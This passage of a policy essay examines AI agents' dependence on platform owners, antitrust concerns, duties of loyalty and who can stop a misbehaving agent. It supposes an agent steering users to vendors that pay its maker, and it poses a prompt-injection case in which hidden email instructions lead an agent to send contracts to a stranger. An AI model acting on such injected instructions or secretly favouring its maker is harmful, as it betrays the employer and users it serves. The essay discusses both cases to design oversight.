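Microsoft has tried to reassure governments. Milward told MPs that the company would defend government customers in US courts, and that some of its cloud software can run disconnected from Microsoft for a time. A lawsuit may come too late for an organisation that has already lost its email. The disconnected service would help more, but only for the work it covers. An agent whose model runs in an American data centre would still stop.

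Governments other than the United States can also cause a cut-off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft can also cut off customers under its own policies. In September 2025 it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had stored data from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Many people who object to the treatment of Khan would approve of that decision, but it depends on the same power to withdraw services.

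### Whom do agents work for?

The Open Markets Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against monopolies, thinks agents will make such power much greater. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises the argument of the institute's November 2026 report, *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, which Colville co-wrote. The article argues that companies want a personal agent to become the one interface through which people shop, read news and deal with government. Google, Meta and Microsoft start with a large advantage because they can connect their agents to products that people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft, including Gmail, Outlook and their document editors.

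If users then become locked in, the winning companies could charge sellers high commissions, favour advertisers and help set a different price for each buyer based on personal data. These companies, or states with influence over them, could also use people's dependence on agents for political coercion.

In June 2026 the Open Markets Institute published *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard, one of its senior fellows. Hubbard distinguishes the question in its title from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. An agent could book a flight as requested and still choose a fare that earns its maker a commission. Lawyers and estate agents have legal duties to put their clients first, and she wants the same duties to apply to AI agents that do similar work. She also calls for audits, interoperability and protection against surveillance.

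The question is harder at work, because the employer pays for the agent but the employee uses it. If the sales manager asks Claude for advice about a dispute with the finance director, the manager's interests may differ from the employer's. A duty to the client would at least bar the agent's maker from secretly putting its own interests ahead of both. Proving a breach would still require something like the 200-request audit, or a rule requiring makers to disclose every commission.

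Hubbard proposes modelling consumer data protections on those that corporate users already have. Her proposal implies that surveillance is a less severe problem in offices than at home.

Some of the institute's case describes events, and much of it is forecast:

| Claim | What has happened | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies will favour their own agents | Google, Meta and Microsoft have connected agents to their own products | Users will find it too hard to leave |
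| Agents will steer people towards products that pay | Google favoured its own service in shopping searches | Agents will do this widely |
| Agents will enable personal pricing | Colville cites no case involving an agent | Sellers and agent makers will use private data to raise prices |
| Control of agents will allow political coercion | US orders have restricted both office software and AI models | An agent company will coerce people for its own political ends |

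The forecasts could still prove right, since personal agents only reached the mass market in mid-2026. But Colville lists six companies that have released one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In a white paper, ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, interprets the rapid release of new models as a sign of intense rivalry. Colville accepts that the risks are lower when users can easily change agents, so the argument depends heavily on users being locked in. So far, an agent's memory is probably easier to give up than an office suite.

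The evidence is strongest for coercion, and in the main cases a government started it. Even if a large technology company were broken up, the US government could still sanction a customer of each part.

### Do separate owners check each other?

When Microsoft runs the mailbox and Anthropic runs the agent, each has a reason to watch the other. If Claude began to favour vendors that paid Anthropic, Microsoft would gain by exposing this and offering Copilot instead. If Microsoft's search hid useful messages from Claude, Anthropic would gain by complaining. An AI company has already made complaints of this kind to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A sales manager probably wouldn't notice either problem on their own.

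When one company owns both the frontier model and the office suite, as Google does, no outside partner has both the inside knowledge and the motive to expose a model that steers users. Other suites still compete for Google's customers, and regulators can investigate. But a customer that suspects Gemini of steering users in Gmail has to find the evidence itself or persuade a regulator to look.

Separate ownership is a weaker check than it appears. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells computing power to Anthropic, so it profits when either does well. All three companies are American, so one US order could stop the mailbox and the model together. When a job needs two suppliers, either can halt it. If each had an independent 2% chance of cutting off a given customer in a year, the customer's total risk would be almost 4%. A second supplier for each part reduces this risk. For an agent,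 that could mean an open-weight model on the employer's own computers, which no model maker can switch off.

In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that AI applications should have guaranteed access to read data from services like Slack and Gmail when users permit it, and to send email and make calendar arrangements for them. Rules that force such access would weaken surface owners, but could also let one successful agent gather organisations' work context across every suite, which no surface owner can do now. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish the danger that existing platforms shut agents out from the danger that powerful agents become gatekeepers themselves and steer demand.

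*AI Neutrality* (2026) addresses part of the second danger. It recommends a neutrality rule for model makers that sell to companies they also compete with, similar to one that legal scholar Tim Wu proposed for broadband providers in 2003. Such a rule would make it harder for Anthropic to do what it did to Windsurf. But it would govern how a model maker treats other developers, not what its own agent recommends to a sales manager, so it would need something like Hubbard's duty alongside it.

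Forced access also spreads data more widely. If an employer tries three outside agents on the same email thread, four companies may hold copies instead of one. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about their users' friends, and a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed gathered data on up to 87 million. The customer in the renewal is in a similar position, because the sales manager's employer can let an agent read the customer's emails without asking the customer.

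Companies that don't want to give others access also use privacy as an argument. MLex reported that Google had objected on privacy grounds to an EU plan that would make it share search data with other AI companies, and that a Commission official replied, "we're not convinced". An equal-access rule could include conditions on how data is stored and deleted, which would address much of the genuine privacy concern.

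### Who should be able to stop an agent?

Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an email, and the agent that reads it starts sending signed contracts to a stranger. Three parties can stop it:

| | What it can stop | What it knows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Any agent's access to its own data | What the agent was supposed to do | May not notice for days |
| Surface owner | One agent's access at every customer | Unusual requests across many customers | May use the power against a rival |
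| Model maker | Its own agent, in every program it uses | Faults in the model and how to fix them | Loses money by stopping its own product |

A theft in August 2025 shows why the employer's power to withdraw permission isn't enough. Criminals stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft went on for more than a week before Drift's owner and Salesforce cancelled all the product's tokens at once. If every customer had needed to find the problem and withdraw its own permission, many would have acted much later.

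A surface owner could use the power to block an agent everywhere to shut out a competitor. Microsoft could keep this power for emergencies if it had to tell customers and the agent's maker the reason at once, restore access after a few days unless an independent reviewer agreed to a longer block, and apply the same standard to Copilot. A mistaken block of three days would inconvenience an employer with renewals due, but one of three months could put a start-up out of business.

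The model maker should be able to stop its own agent, since it can fix a fault that affects every customer. But it should not be the only one with that power, because it may not know that a message Claude sent broke the employer's rules, and it may hesitate to admit that its product is unsafe.

A fault is hardest to deal with when the surface owner also owns the agent. If Copilot wrongly sends the contracts, Microsoft is responsible for both the agent and the emergency block, and only Microsoft can stop the agent at every customer. The employer therefore needs to be able to switch off Copilot without losing its own email, and it needs a log it can show to an outside investigator.

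The employer is the safest holder of the power for everyday decisions, because it owns the contracts and bears the loss if it stops an agent too late or without good reason. A company of 300 people may have nobody watching at night, but its administrator could set a limit in advance, such as suspending any agent that tries to send more than 20 contracts in an hour. But Khan's case shows that an organisation can be able to disconnect its own users and still be unable to keep one of them connected.
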